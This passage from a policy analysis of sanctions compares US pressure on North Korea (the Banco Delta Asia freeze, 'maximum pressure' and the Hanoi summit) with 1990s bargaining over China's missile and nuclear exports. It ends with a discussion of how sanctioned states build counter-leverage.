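| March to June 2007: relief promised but not delivered | North Korea withholds its concession until it is paid | Nothing moves | North Korea kept Yongbyon running |
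| After June 2007: money returned | Concessions dry up unless other rewards replace it | The parties carry out the agreement | North Korea shut down Yongbyon and began disabling it, but talks collapsed in 2008 |

The first period counts against the idea that financial pressure alone would make North Korea concede. Asher could reply that a year is not long, and that the pressure might have worked if Washington had kept it up. Nobody can test that, because Washington returned the money.

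A more informative comparison is between December 2006, when North Korea refused to discuss its nuclear programme, and February 2007, when it agreed to shut down Yongbyon. It had already tested a bomb, and new United Nations sanctions were already in force, before the December talks. The main changes after those talks were the meeting in Berlin and the American promise about the bank. Tracey may well be right that Chinese pressure and the UN sanctions also helped to bring North Korea back, but they don't easily explain why it refused in December and agreed in February.

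April and July 2007 make an even cleaner comparison. The demand and the promised fuel were the same in both months, but North Korea had its money only in July, when it shut down Yongbyon. This is good evidence that it would not have done so that summer without the transfer.

This evidence partly supports both sides. North Korea clearly valued the money, since it held up a much larger aid package to get it, so the freeze gave Washington leverage. But the United States gained nothing from that leverage until it agreed to end the freeze. The transfer also reassured North Korea, which, according to Hill, saw it as a test of whether Washington would keep its part of the February deal.

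It is harder to show that the talks would have gone well without the freeze. The September 2005 statement left open who would act first. The parties also agreed only to discuss, "at an appropriate time", giving North Korea a light-water reactor, which it was still demanding in December 2006. The November 2005 round could easily have failed over these questions. North Korea may also have welcomed an excuse to stay away while it prepared its nuclear test.

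The freeze probably helped bring about the shutdown of Yongbyon, but with serious drawbacks. In September 2005 North Korea had already promised, on paper, to give up its whole nuclear programme. By the time it shut down a single complex nearly two years later, it had tested a bomb, and the United States had spent months removing an obstacle it had created.

### A penalty that diplomats could not switch off

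Hill could promise to resolve the banking dispute, but the penalty had three parts and he controlled none of them:

| Part of the penalty | Who controlled it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on Banco Delta Asia | The Treasury | The Treasury withdrew it in August 2020 |
| The frozen accounts | Macau's authorities | Macau released the money in June 2007 |
| Other banks' refusal to deal with North Korea | The banks | Washington could not order them to resume business |

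The Treasury said in *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta Asia* that it might lift the ban if responsible managers and owners took long-term control of the bank. This condition had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, so North Korea could not have met it by dismantling its reactors. Section 311 measures are easier to reverse when they apply directly to the party that has to change. The Treasury listed Ukraine in 2002, for example, and removed it in April 2003 after Ukraine tightened its money-laundering laws.

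The State Department had a chance to object before the action began, because the law required the Treasury to consult the secretary of state and consider the effect on foreign policy. Tracey suggests that officials may have wanted to sabotage the talks, failed to coordinate, or coordinated but underestimated how strongly banks would react. He concludes that Washington seems to have exploited a lucky accident. Asher says his team had foreseen why freezing a small sum would cause so much disruption, though he was defending his own policy. Even if he is right, that doesn't show his team had planned how to remove the penalty.

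The banks' caution was the hardest effect of the freeze to undo, because Washington could return the $25 million but couldn't restore North Korea's access to banks. Asher expected the effects to linger until North Korea behaved like a normal member of the financial system. A month after the February agreement, Klingner (2007) warned in *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal* that it was unrealistic for North Korea to expect its financial isolation to end.

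Bargaining over a law-enforcement measure can also weaken it. Tracey argues that Section 311 worked because banks respected common standards against money laundering, and that they may stop if Washington trades those standards for diplomatic concessions. This gives the Treasury a good reason to resist a deal. Asher objected to returning what he called "dirty money" at all. In *Secondary Sanctions Against Chinese Institutions* (2017), Zarate told the Senate that governments and companies should isolate North Korea's illicit business "regardless of the state of diplomacy". That makes sense as a way to fight crime or slow a weapons programme, but it is a policy of denial, so diplomats can't offer to lift the pressure in return for concessions.

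Once Washington returned the money, it could not take it back if North Korea broke the agreement. The fuel oil was a better bargaining tool in this respect, because the other governments could deliver it in stages and stop if that happened.

Tracey doubted that such measures would have as dramatic an effect on a less isolated country such as Iran. The banking sanctions on Iran did more damage than he expected, but they also proved hard to reverse.

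## What did maximum pressure on North Korea achieve in 2017–2019?

A decade after the dispute over Banco Delta Asia, the United States set out to squeeze North Korea's whole economy. Kim Jong Un, who had taken power in 2011, then suspended his nuclear and long-range missile tests and met President Trump three times. But he gave up none of his weapons, and in November 2026 he ignored Trump's public invitations to a fourth meeting.

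### Sanctions and threats

The Trump administration called this policy "maximum pressure", a name it later reused for Iran. The policy relied mainly on three resolutions that the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in 2017. *Security Council Committee established pursuant to resolution 1718 (2006)*, by the UN committee that oversees the sanctions, summarises the resolutions.

| Resolution | What it followed | New export bans | Fuel and labour |
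|---|---|---|---|
| 2371 (5 August) | Two long-range missile tests | Coal, iron, lead, seafood | Other countries may not hire additional North Korean workers |
| 2375 (11 September) | A nuclear test | Textiles | At most 2 million barrels of refined oil a year; no new work permits |
| 2397 (22 December) | Another long-range missile test | Food, machinery, electrical equipment, wood | At most 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year; workers abroad must go home within 24 months |

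North Korea imported 4.5 million barrels of refined oil in 2016, according to American figures in Inquirer's *UN Security Council imposes new sanctions on North Korea*, so the last cap on these imports would have cut its legal supply by nearly 90%. Zang (2023), in *Implications of International Sanctions on North Korea's Balance of Foreign Exchanges*, considers the 2016–17 resolutions to be, in effect, a comprehensive trade embargo.

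Trump also threatened war. In August 2017 he promised "fire and fury", and in September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. His UN ambassador, Nikki Haley, warned that month, "We will act to stop it ourselves," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017).

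The United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017) records that the Security Council did offer, in Resolution 2397, to suspend or lift the sanctions if North Korea complied. But complying meant giving up every nuclear weapon and the whole ballistic missile programme, and North Korea had little assurance about what would happen afterwards. Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, had said in the summer of 2017 that Washington did not seek to change or topple the regime, hurry reunification or send troops north. But in September Russia's ambassador complained that the sponsors of Resolution 2375 were reluctant to reaffirm these "four nos".

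### How much did the sanctions hurt?

Nearly all of North Korea's trade is with China, which at first enforced the sanctions strictly. In *UN Sanctions Continue to Devastate North Korean Trade*, Brown found from Chinese customs data that China's imports from North Korea fell by 88% in 2018, to $195 million. China's exports to North Korea fell by only 34%, to about $2 billion, because it kept selling food and other consumer goods. Sales of machinery and vehicles almost stopped. China had normally sold North Korea about 6,000 trucks a year, but in 2018 it sold 20.

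Kyoochul Kim (2020), in *Finding Loopholes in Sanctions*, notes that North Korea's exports in 2019 were only 9% of their 2016 level, yet the price of rice and the market exchange rate stayed fairly stable. Fuel prices jumped at times but returned to normal. Kim thinks they came back down because ships secretly transferred oil at sea, perhaps enough to keep supplies close to their earlier level. Zang finds the steady exchange rate perplexing, because a country that loses most of its export income should run short of foreign currency. Smuggling and cybertheft may have replaced some of the lost income.

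*The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence of serious harm. It uses mentions of companies in North Korean state newspapers to work out what each county made, and satellite images to measure how brightly each was lit at night. Counties that depended more on banned exports became dimmer relative to others. Market prices of goods that North Korea could no longer legally import rose by 38% on average, though not in Pyongyang. Using a model based on these data, the paper estimates that the sanctions cut manufacturing output by 12.9% and real income by 15.3%.

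These findings can be reconciled. Researchers watch rice and fuel most closely, and North Korea could still buy or smuggle both, while factories and provincial towns probably suffered more. *Efficacy of Economic Sanctions against North Korea* (Park, 2022) also finds that each additional sanction widened the gap in night-time brightness between Pyongyang and the rest of the country by about 0.4%. Kim Jong Un may therefore have shielded the people whose support he needs most.

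Estimates of total output are less reliable, because it is unclear how to value output in an economy that mixes private markets with opaque state pricing (Katzeff Silberstein, *North Korea's negative growth in 2017*). South Korea's central bank estimated that output fell 3.5% in 2017, fell 4.1% in 2018 (*Gross Domestic Product Estimates for North Korea in 2018*, 2019) and grew 0.4% in 2019, which would leave it about 7% below its 2016 level. Drought caused part of the 2018 fall (38 North, *North Korea's economic contraction in 2018*).

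### From the last missile test to Singapore

On 29 November 2017 North Korea tested the Hwasong-15, a missile that could apparently reach the whole American mainland, and Kim announced that his country had completed its nuclear force. On 1 January he said that North Korea might send a team to the Winter Olympics in South Korea the following month. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, had wanted talks since taking office in May 2017 and quickly welcomed the idea. Kim sent his sister, Kim Yo Jong, to the opening ceremony.

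In March 2018, South Korean envoys brought Trump an invitation from Kim, and he accepted it the same day. Kim then announced that he would stop testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and in May North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site.

The summit nearly fell through over what would happen to North Korea if it disarmed. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had suggested Libya as a model, and North Korea threatened to cancel. Pauly notes that North Korea cites Muammar Qaddafi's fate as a reason never to give up its weapons. Trump had also left the Iran nuclear deal only five weeks before the summit, which gave Kim a new reason to doubt that an American promise of sanctions relief would last.

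Kim and Trump met in Singapore on 12 June 2018. In a joint statement, Trump promised security guarantees and Kim promised to work towards "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". They set no timetable and did not define the phrase, which North Korea has often taken to include an end to American nuclear protection of South Korea. Trump also suspended large military exercises with South Korea.

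The most concrete arms control of the period came from the two Koreas. In September 2018 they agreed to no-fly zones near their border, removed some guard posts and set rules for their navies in disputed waters. Pauly thinks these measures reassured both sides. Each side limited its conventional forces in return for the other doing the same, and sanctions relief was not part of the exchange. The agreement broke down in 2023–24, after relations had worsened.

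### Why Hanoi ended without a deal

Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said afterwards that his country had offered to dismantle all the plutonium and uranium facilities at the Yongbyon complex, with American experts present. In return, he said, it wanted relief from five UN resolutions of 2016–17, and only from the parts that hurt civilians. Trump said North Korea had wanted the sanctions lifted "in their entirety".

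The two accounts are closer than they sound. The parts Ri wanted lifted covered ordinary trade, where the sanctions did most of their damage. The remaining sanctions would mostly have targeted weapons, particular people and companies, and luxury goods.

Washington wanted much more than the closure of Yongbyon. It believed that North Korea also enriched uranium at other sites, and the closure would not have removed any existing bombs or missiles. Trump reportedly handed Kim a written request to transfer all of North Korea's nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States.

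Each side had reason to refuse the other's offer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that relief from the 2016–17 sanctions was worth 10 to Kim, Yongbyon 4 and the rest of his weapons programme 20. He would gain 6 from his own proposal but lose 14 under the American one. Washington could reasonably refuse Kim's proposal because it would use up nearly all its economic leverage and leave the rest of the weapons programme in place. It would also struggle to restore the sanctions if Kim cheated. The resolutions on North Korea had no snapback like the one in the Iran deal, so China or Russia could veto any attempt.

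On these numbers, though, both sides might have preferred a smaller trade, such as Yongbyon for half the relief. Trump apparently looked for one. Bolton recalls in his memoir that Trump asked whether Kim would settle for a partial reduction in sanctions, and that Kim refused. Perhaps Kim valued Yongbyon more than outsiders assumed, or thought Trump wanted a deal badly enough to grant the full relief.

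The comparison with Iran suggests that a lack of heavier sanctions was not the main obstacle to a deal with North Korea. Kim and colleagues' estimate of North Korea's income loss is about as large as the loss analysts attributed to the sanctions on Iran. But Iran had no bomb, and Washington let it keep some enrichment. North Korea had dozens of warheads or the material for them, and Washington wanted it to give up its entire nuclear program.

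Trump and Kim met briefly at the border between the Koreas in June 2019. Their officials held one day of talks in Stockholm that October, but the talks failed.

Supporters of maximum pressure could say that Washington gave it too little time. Kim and colleagues doubted that North Korea could keep importing so much more than it exported, and estimated that closing the gap would cut output by another 9.1%. But in January 2020 North Korea shut its own borders against Covid-19, and its trade with China fell by roughly 80% that year. It endured this deeper isolation without making any nuclear concession. (This isn't a clean test, because the government had chosen the closure and could end it.)

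### Why did Kim agree to meet?

In April 2018, the economist Kim Byung-yeon said that sanctions might have played the main role in pushing North Korea to seek a way out of its isolation (Shim 2018). Kim Jong Un's requests support this. Kyoochul Kim writes that lifting sanctions was reportedly the North Korean leader's most important request in Singapore and certainly his main one in Hanoi. Ri, however, said that North Korea cared more about security and had asked for sanctions relief because it thought military steps would be harder for Washington to take.

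The timing weakens the sanctions explanation but doesn't rule it out. Kim made his Olympic offer ten days after the Security Council adopted Resolution 2397, when most of the fall in trade was still to come. But North Korea's coal exports had already dropped from $1.2 billion in 2016 to $400 million in 2017, according to Zang, and Kim could see that trade would fall further.

Alternatively, Kim Jong Un may have been ready to talk because he had finished his tests and could bargain from strength. Kim and colleagues note that the pause in testing after the last sanctions may suggest that the sanctions worked. But the pause began after the missile test of 29 November, more than three weeks before Resolution 2397, and Kim Jong Un had just said that his nuclear force was complete. That claim seems to have been premature, because North Korea had tested the new missile only once, on a steep path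 that could not show whether a warhead would survive a normal flight to the United States. If he had cared only about perfecting his weapons, he would probably have kept testing, so something else made stopping attractive, plausibly sanctions or the danger of war.

Kim also had willing counterparts in Trump and Moon. North Korean leaders had wanted a summit with an American president since the 1990s, but earlier presidents had refused one without clear progress first. Trump's willingness explains why the diplomacy took the form of summits, but the presence of willing counterparts can't account for North Korea's interest in early 2018, because Moon had proposed military talks in July 2017 and received no answer. Between then and January, North Korea tested its longest-range missile and came under much heavier sanctions.

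The most likely account combines these explanations. The missile test let Kim stop testing without looking weak, the sanctions gave him something to ask for in the form of relief, and Moon and Trump were willing to meet him. Trump's threats may also have helped, partly by frightening South Korea into mediating. Kim did not need to intend to disarm, because he could get the meetings just by pausing his tests.

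### How the pressure eroded

Trump said shortly before the Singapore summit that he no longer wanted to use the term "maximum pressure", but China was still enforcing the sanctions when he and Kim met in Hanoi. Asiapress (2019) reported that Chinese officials had tightened customs checks and cracked down on smuggling in early 2019. North Korea's exports to China fell by another 20% in the first quarter. Weak Chinese enforcement on land therefore can't explain why the Hanoi summit failed, although oil was already getting through by sea.

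The coalition later split. In December 2019 China and Russia proposed lifting some of the sanctions they had voted for, including the bans on textiles and seafood. In 2022, after North Korea had resumed long-range missile tests, they vetoed new sanctions. The Council had said in Resolution 2397 that it would cut North Korea's oil supply further after such a test, but the vetoes prevented it from doing so.

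In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had investigated sanctions violations since 2009, and the panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions remained legally in force, but governments lost their most authoritative common source on who was breaking them. Kyoochul Kim had relied on the panel's reports on oil transfers at sea. The United States, South Korea, Japan and several other countries later set up a monitoring group outside the UN.

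Russia, once a reluctant enforcer of sanctions, had become North Korea's ally, and the two signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024. North Korea has since sent about 14,000 to 15,000 troops to support Russia's war in Ukraine, according to Ukrainian and South Korean estimates in *Trump says he might meet with North Korea's Kim Jong Un* (2026). The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026) reports that North Korea receives economic and military support in return.

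North Korea's official trade with China has recovered only partly. It was $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, according to a headline in Head Topics' *South Korea says China unlikely to have accepted North Korea nuclear status* (2026). At that pace it would reach about $3 billion for the year. Judging by the customs figures in the South China Morning Post, it was roughly $5 billion in 2017 and $2.4 billion in 2018.

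Stolen money may matter more. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, about half of what the country earned from exports in 2016. North Korea has denied stealing cryptocurrency, and thieves can rarely turn all the money from such a large theft into usable cash. But if the FBI is right, a ban on coal and textiles now cuts off a smaller share of North Korea's potential income.

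### Contact with Pyongyang at the end of 2026

On 16 November 2026 Trump told reporters that he might meet Kim in China that week, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Kim didn't come, and state media showed him visiting a ski resort, a sacred mountain and a naval university. Trump said there had been "too many meetings" and that the two would meet "at some point". In an AFP report carried by The Standard, Lim Eul-chul, a South Korean professor, said he doubted there had been any concrete contact behind the scenes.

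North Korea hasn't ruled out talks. Kim Yo Jong said on 4 November that dialogue was an option but not a necessity, and that there was no reason for it unless Washington dropped its "hostile policy", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea says dialogue with US option but not must* (2026). Three weeks later, her brother told workers at nuclear facilities to expand production and said he would treat any attempt to deny North Korea's nuclear status as a declaration of war, the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026) reported, citing North Korean state media.

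Disagreement over what the talks would be about is now the obstacle. According to The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026), a South Korean official said on 3 December that North Korea wants talks on the premise that it has nuclear weapons, and that the United States does not accept this premise. Trump has himself called North Korea a nuclear power, but the United States still refuses concessions without full denuclearisation, according to Cole's *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (2026). Lim thinks Kim concluded from Hanoi that the United States is untrustworthy whichever party governs it. This is an outsider's guess about Kim's thinking, but his growing arsenal and Russian support would give him less reason to negotiate even if he trusted Trump.

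China is unlikely to put pressure on Kim. He made a state visit to Beijing on 1 and 2 December, the first by a North Korean leader in 44 years, and neither government publicly mentioned denuclearisation afterwards. South Korean officials deny that this means China has accepted North Korea as a nuclear power. They are watching for clues in the talks that Trump and President Xi Jinping expect to hold at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, and in North Korea's year-end party meetings. In Hanoi, Kim had offered to dismantle the Yongbyon complex, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has reported that North Korea is expanding uranium enrichment there, according to Fakti.bg's *Trump: I will meet Kim when the time is right* (2026).

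## Did American sanctions change China's missile and nuclear exports in the 1990s?

In the 1990s the United States put pressure on China because Chinese firms were selling missile and nuclear technology to Pakistan and Iran. Between 1991 and 2000 Beijing made five main promises to restrict these sales, each while the United States was threatening a penalty or offering to remove one. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials from both countries, is the fullest account of these bargains.

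### M-11 missiles for Pakistan

In the late 1980s Chinese firms were seeking foreign buyers for two new missiles, the M-9 and the M-11. They signed a preliminary contract to sell M-9s to Syria and were close to a similar deal with Pakistan for M-11s. Washington wanted China to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement to restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. China gave the M-11's range as 290 kilometres with a load of 800 kilograms, and so considered it exempt. The Americans disagreed, because the missile would fly further with a 500-kilogram load.

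In mid-1990 American intelligence detected that China had sold Pakistan an M-11 training missile and a launcher. In June 1991 President George H. W. Bush imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies. He also blocked sales of fast computers to China and new licences for American satellites to be launched on Chinese rockets.

Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing in November 1991, on the first public visit by a senior American official since the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. China agreed to observe the MTCR's guidelines, and the United States lifted the sanctions after China put the promise in writing early in 1992. Baker told Congress that the promise covered the M-11. Years later he conceded that it probably didn't. He recalled in his memoirs that the Chinese had insisted on "intends to observe" instead of "will observe".

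For most of 1992 China seemed to comply. It cancelled the Syrian sale and apparently held back the M-11s. But in 1993 the Clinton administration imposed sanctions again, over missile technology for Pakistan. On 4 October 1994 the United States agreed to lift those sanctions, and China promised not to export any missile inherently capable of carrying a 500-kilogram payload 300 kilometres, which closed the loophole for the M-11.

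### Ring magnets for Pakistan

In early 1996 the American press reported that a subsidiary of China's state nuclear corporation had sold 5,000 custom-made ring magnets to a Pakistani laboratory. The laboratory, which international inspectors had no access to, used such magnets in centrifuges that enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, but its diplomats pointed out that ring magnets weren't on the international lists of controlled nuclear goods.

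A 1994 American law required sanctions on any country that had "wilfully" helped another to build a nuclear bomb. At worst, the president would have had to cancel $10 billion in loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. The State Department approved no new loans of this kind for about three months while the two sides negotiated. Relations were already very bad. In March 1996 China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States had sent two aircraft carrier groups.

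On 11 May China declared that it would not assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. It confirmed privately that this ruled out selling them ring magnets. Secretary of State Warren Christopher then decided against sanctions, saying he had no evidence that China's central government had knowingly helped Pakistan's weapons programme.

### Nuclear cooperation with Iran

China also planned to sell Iran a small research reactor and two power reactors. The NPT allowed such sales, so Washington was asking for more than the treaty required.

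China cancelled the sale of a research reactor to Iran in the autumn of 1992, shortly before Congress voted on whether to make normal tariffs on Chinese goods conditional on China's conduct. American officials said at the time that China would make the cancellation permanent if Congress left the tariffs alone, and would otherwise feel free to sell the reactor. President Bush had vetoed the conditions, and the Senate lacked the votes to override him. In 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher gave China an intelligence report on Iran's search for bomb materials, and some months later China also suspended its sale of power reactors to Iran.

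The bargain of 1997 was larger. The United States and China had signed an agreement on civil nuclear trade in 1985, but no president had been willing to give Congress the assurances needed to bring it into force. President Clinton's officials offered to do so if China met four conditions:

- end its help to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and uninspected facilities;
- join an international body that controls nuclear exports;
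- set up an effective system of export controls;
- curtail nuclear cooperation with Iran.

China had met all four, at least on paper, by the time President Jiang Zemin visited Washington that October. It cancelled the power reactors and a uranium conversion plant, and promised in writing not to start any new nuclear projects in Iran.

American reactors were not much of a reward by then. China was scaling back its nuclear plans and already had trouble combining French, Canadian and Russian designs. By 2002 it had bought no American reactors. Medeiros concludes that Jiang made the concessions mainly to ensure a successful summit, the first state visit to the United States by a Chinese leader since 1985.

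### Missile parts and the pledge of 2000

On 21 November 2000 China said that it had no intention of helping any country to develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish rules on missile exports. In return Clinton waived sanctions over the M-11. His administration had taken eight years to conclude that Chinese organisations had sent complete missiles to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, a 2015 report for Congress. (American law set much heavier penalties for complete missiles than for parts, so the administration had a reason not to reach this conclusion sooner.)

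A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile parts in the first months of 2001. In September President George W. Bush's administration imposed sanctions on the company and stopped satellite exports to China. Beijing published the missile rules on 25 August 2002, two months before Jiang was due to meet Bush.

### Why these penalties could be traded away

Washington could withhold permission for satellite launches that Chinese missile firms wanted to sell. A launch earned them $15–30 million, and in the early 1990s most of their customers had American-made satellites, which needed American permission to be launched in China. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, one of the two companies that Bush penalised in 1991, sold launches as well as missile technology. The people who might profit from exporting missiles could therefore lose money by doing so, whereas sanctions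 that hurt a whole economy rarely have this effect.

The president could also remove most of these penalties himself. He could license a satellite or waive a sanction without asking dozens of banks or allies to change their behaviour, which American diplomats had to do over North Korea's money in Macau. When a law required sanctions, his officials still had some freedom in deciding what the evidence showed, and Christopher used that freedom in 1996.

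Congress was more useful in negotiations with China than in those with Iran in 2015, when it made lasting sanctions relief hard to promise. China was worried about a penalty that Congress had not yet imposed and that the president could veto. Congress made the threat believable, while the president could still promise to block the penalty.

In the bargaining model, *q* (the chance that China would be punished even if it complied) and *v* (the value of what it had to give up) were both fairly low. A batch of magnets was worth little to China compared with $10 billion in loan guarantees. According to the Arms Control Association's book review *Sanctions for Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, David Cortright and Thomas Biersteker argue more generally that sanctions work better alongside incentives than alone.

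The same flexibility led Washington to accept vague promises. After the May 1996 pledge, a senior American official admitted that he couldn't be sure China defined "assistance" as the United States did. Some inducements also carried risks. Congress worried that China was gaining missile technology through the satellite launches.

### How well did China keep its promises?

| Promise | What happened next |
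|---|---|
| 1991–92: observe the MTCR's guidelines | China cancelled the M-9 sale to Syria, but Washington later concluded that Pakistan had received complete M-11s |
| 1994: export no missiles above the MTCR's limits | Sales of complete missiles of this class apparently stopped; sales of parts and know-how continued |
| 1996: give no help to uninspected nuclear facilities | American intelligence still called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, and in 2003 could not rule out continuing contacts |
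| 1997: start no new nuclear projects in Iran | China stopped a sale of chemicals to Iran in 1998, but American officials had doubts about some firms by 2003 |
| 2000: give no help with nuclear-capable missiles, and publish export rules | Shipments to Pakistan reportedly continued; the rules appeared 21 months later |

Washington was already looking into the M-11 transfer when Clinton took office in January 1993, so the M-11 finding doesn't show that China broke its 1994 promise. The transfer may not have broken China's earlier promise either, if Baker was right that the M-11 wasn't covered.

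The Iran promise has the best record, though sources differ on how good it is. Medeiros writes that the CIA consistently confirmed China's compliance from 1997 to 2001. But the Congressional Research Service notes that in February 2001 the agency dropped its earlier statement that the promise appeared to be holding. The omission doesn't amount to finding a violation, but it means the CIA's confirmation was no longer consistent.

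Some failures probably came from weak control rather than bad faith. Chinese diplomats said privately that they hadn't known about the ring magnets. Until 1998 the agency that regulated nuclear exports was part of the corporation that sold them, and officials with posts in both carried two sets of business cards. A government in that position can sincerely promise something it can't enforce. But ignorance was also a convenient excuse. In 2004 the head of American military intelligence told the Senate that firms had acted without Beijing's knowledge only "in some cases".

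American sanctions on Chinese firms continued long after the deals stopped. The Obama administration imposed them 18 times between 2009 and the start of 2015, and Washington repeatedly penalised some of the same suppliers. But the Congressional Research Service records no new Chinese commitment in return on the scale of those made in 1994 or 1997. These penalties targeted particular firms and weren't tied to a summit or trade agreement that Beijing wanted. They may still have made it harder for the suppliers to do business, which would count as denial.

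### Missiles for Taiwan

In September 1992 President Bush, far behind in the polls, agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. The planes were built in Texas, a state he needed to win. China regarded the sale as a violation of a 1982 agreement in which the United States had promised to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually.

Medeiros finds that the sale changed China's approach to missile talks. Chinese officials began to argue that arming Taiwan was also a form of proliferation, and that they would respect American security concerns when Washington respected theirs. They said that if the United States could read the 1982 agreement loosely, China could read its missile promises loosely too. Military officers added that Chinese missiles helped Pakistan balance India, just as American weapons were supposed to help Taiwan balance China.

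China failed to trade limits on its missile exports for limits on American arms sales to Taiwan, which continued, but the attempt made its missile promises depend on American behaviour elsewhere. Medeiros also says that Beijing sometimes exported restricted missile items in retaliation. That is plausible, but China agreed to supply the M-11s before the F-16 sale, so anger over Taiwan can at most explain why it went ahead with the deal. Profit and friendship with Pakistan were reason enough to make the contract.

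The F-16 sale also gave China less reason to trust the United States, since China had accepted limits on its missile exports only months earlier. In July 1993 Washington accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces tracked the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia. They found no such chemicals, but the United States never apologised.

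By the end of the decade, Chinese officers were making the same argument about American cooperation with Taiwan and Japan on missile defence. Medeiros (2001) described missile defence as the central security dispute between China and the United States.

### American pressure or Chinese interests?

Medeiros's later book, *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), argues that American diplomacy played a significant and lasting part in China's change of policy, according to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic research project. In his thesis, he writes that this influence depended on whether Chinese officials accepted the rule in question, whether they could enforce it, and what else they wanted from foreign policy.

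China's decision to join the NPT is the best evidence for the view that it acted out of self-interest and concern for its standing. Chinese officials had debated joining since about 1987, as more developing countries signed and the superpowers began to cut their arsenals. After Tiananmen, membership was also a way out of isolation. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. Beijing followed in August, during a visit by the prime minister of Japan, which supplied about 70% of the development aid China received. Hopes of American nuclear trade helped win over China's nuclear industry, but they seem to have been a minor reason for joining. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that concern for its image played a large role in China's arms control policy more generally.

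Commercial changes explain part of the decline in missile sales. Demand for Chinese weapons fell after the Iran–Iraq war, and Iraq's defeat in 1991 hurt their reputation. Many of the Chinese army's trading companies moved into property and hotels, which were more profitable and caused less diplomatic trouble.

China also gained a community of arms control experts in the Foreign Ministry, the armed forces and universities, who helped the government understand its commitments and draft rules to enforce them. Their influence is hard to separate from that of American diplomacy, because talks with Americans had helped train them and had made their subject important in Beijing.

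The United States pressed China hard on both nuclear and missile exports, but China restricted its nuclear exports sooner and more thoroughly, which suggests that pressure wasn't the main reason for the change. By the mid-1990s many Chinese officials thought the NPT made their country safer. But they saw missiles as ordinary weapons and the MTCR as discriminatory, partly because it didn't restrict the strike aircraft that the United States was selling to Taiwan.

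The Iran promise is the strongest evidence that Chinese interests alone don't explain China's export decisions. China gave up legal sales to a friendly country over its military's objections, its nuclear industry gained almost nothing, and the promise came in the week of a summit. The timing isn't conclusive, because a government may save a decision it has already made for a summit, but Chinese negotiators had resisted the demand through several rounds of talks.

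American bargaining therefore seems to have secured China's promise on Iran and hastened its export rules, but China would probably have joined the NPT anyway. Medeiros relies heavily on interviews with diplomats, who may overrate diplomacy, and nobody outside China has seen the leadership's records of these decisions.

### How far does the case travel?

China was much weaker in the 1990s. It was recovering from international isolation, relied on the United States to renew its normal tariff rates each year, and needed American satellites for its launch business. Congress agreed in 2000 to make those tariff rates permanent, which removed one of Washington's best bargaining tools. American controls on advanced chips now deny China something valuable, but China is richer and has more ways to withstand them.

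China's concessions also covered only exports. By refusing to sell Iran a reactor, China lost money and goodwill in Tehran but became no weaker against the United States. An agreement to limit China's own AI systems would require a much larger concession. The precedent is more relevant to a promise to keep dangerous AI systems away from other countries or terrorists, and even then Beijing would need enough control over Chinese firms to honor that promise.

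China did accept one important limit on its own weapons. It stopped testing nuclear weapons in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that September, though it has never ratified it. The deal didn't include relief from American sanctions, and its test ban also covered the United States.

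## How do states under pressure build leverage of their own?

China, Iran and North Korea all created counter-leverage, meaning costs or dangers that a state under pressure can use to bargain back. In the 1990s China had few exports it could withhold to hurt the United States, but by 2025 it could disrupt car factories around the world by delaying export licences for magnets. Iran and North Korea had no comparable exports, so they built nuclear programmes that frightened Washington and sometimes offered to halt them.

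### What counter-leverage changes

In the first example from the bargaining model, the target faced sanctions of 10, with a 20% chance (*q*) that they would continue even if it complied. Complying gained it 8 on average, so it gave up a capability worth 6.

Now suppose the target state finds other customers and halves the damage. Complying then gains it only 4, so it refuses. Or suppose it makes the sanctions hurt the coercer so much that the target sees only a 70% chance they will last. Complying then gains it 5, and it still refuses. In both cases the coercer can still get a deal by asking for less or adding a reward.

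The target can also create something new to trade away. Suppose it builds an enrichment plant that is worth 2 to it and does 5 of harm to the coercer. If sanctions relief helps the target as much as it hurts the coercer, closing the plant in exchange for relief worth between 2 and 5 leaves both better off than if the plant kept running. The coercer is still worse off than before the plant existed. If the plant is worth 7 to the target, no such trade exists.

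Outsiders see the same plant whether the sanctioned state intends to trade it away or keep it. The state may overstate the plant's value to win larger concessions, and its leaders may not have decided whether to give it up. The plant can also become more valuable to them over time, as engineers learn by running the machines and the programme gains supporters at home.

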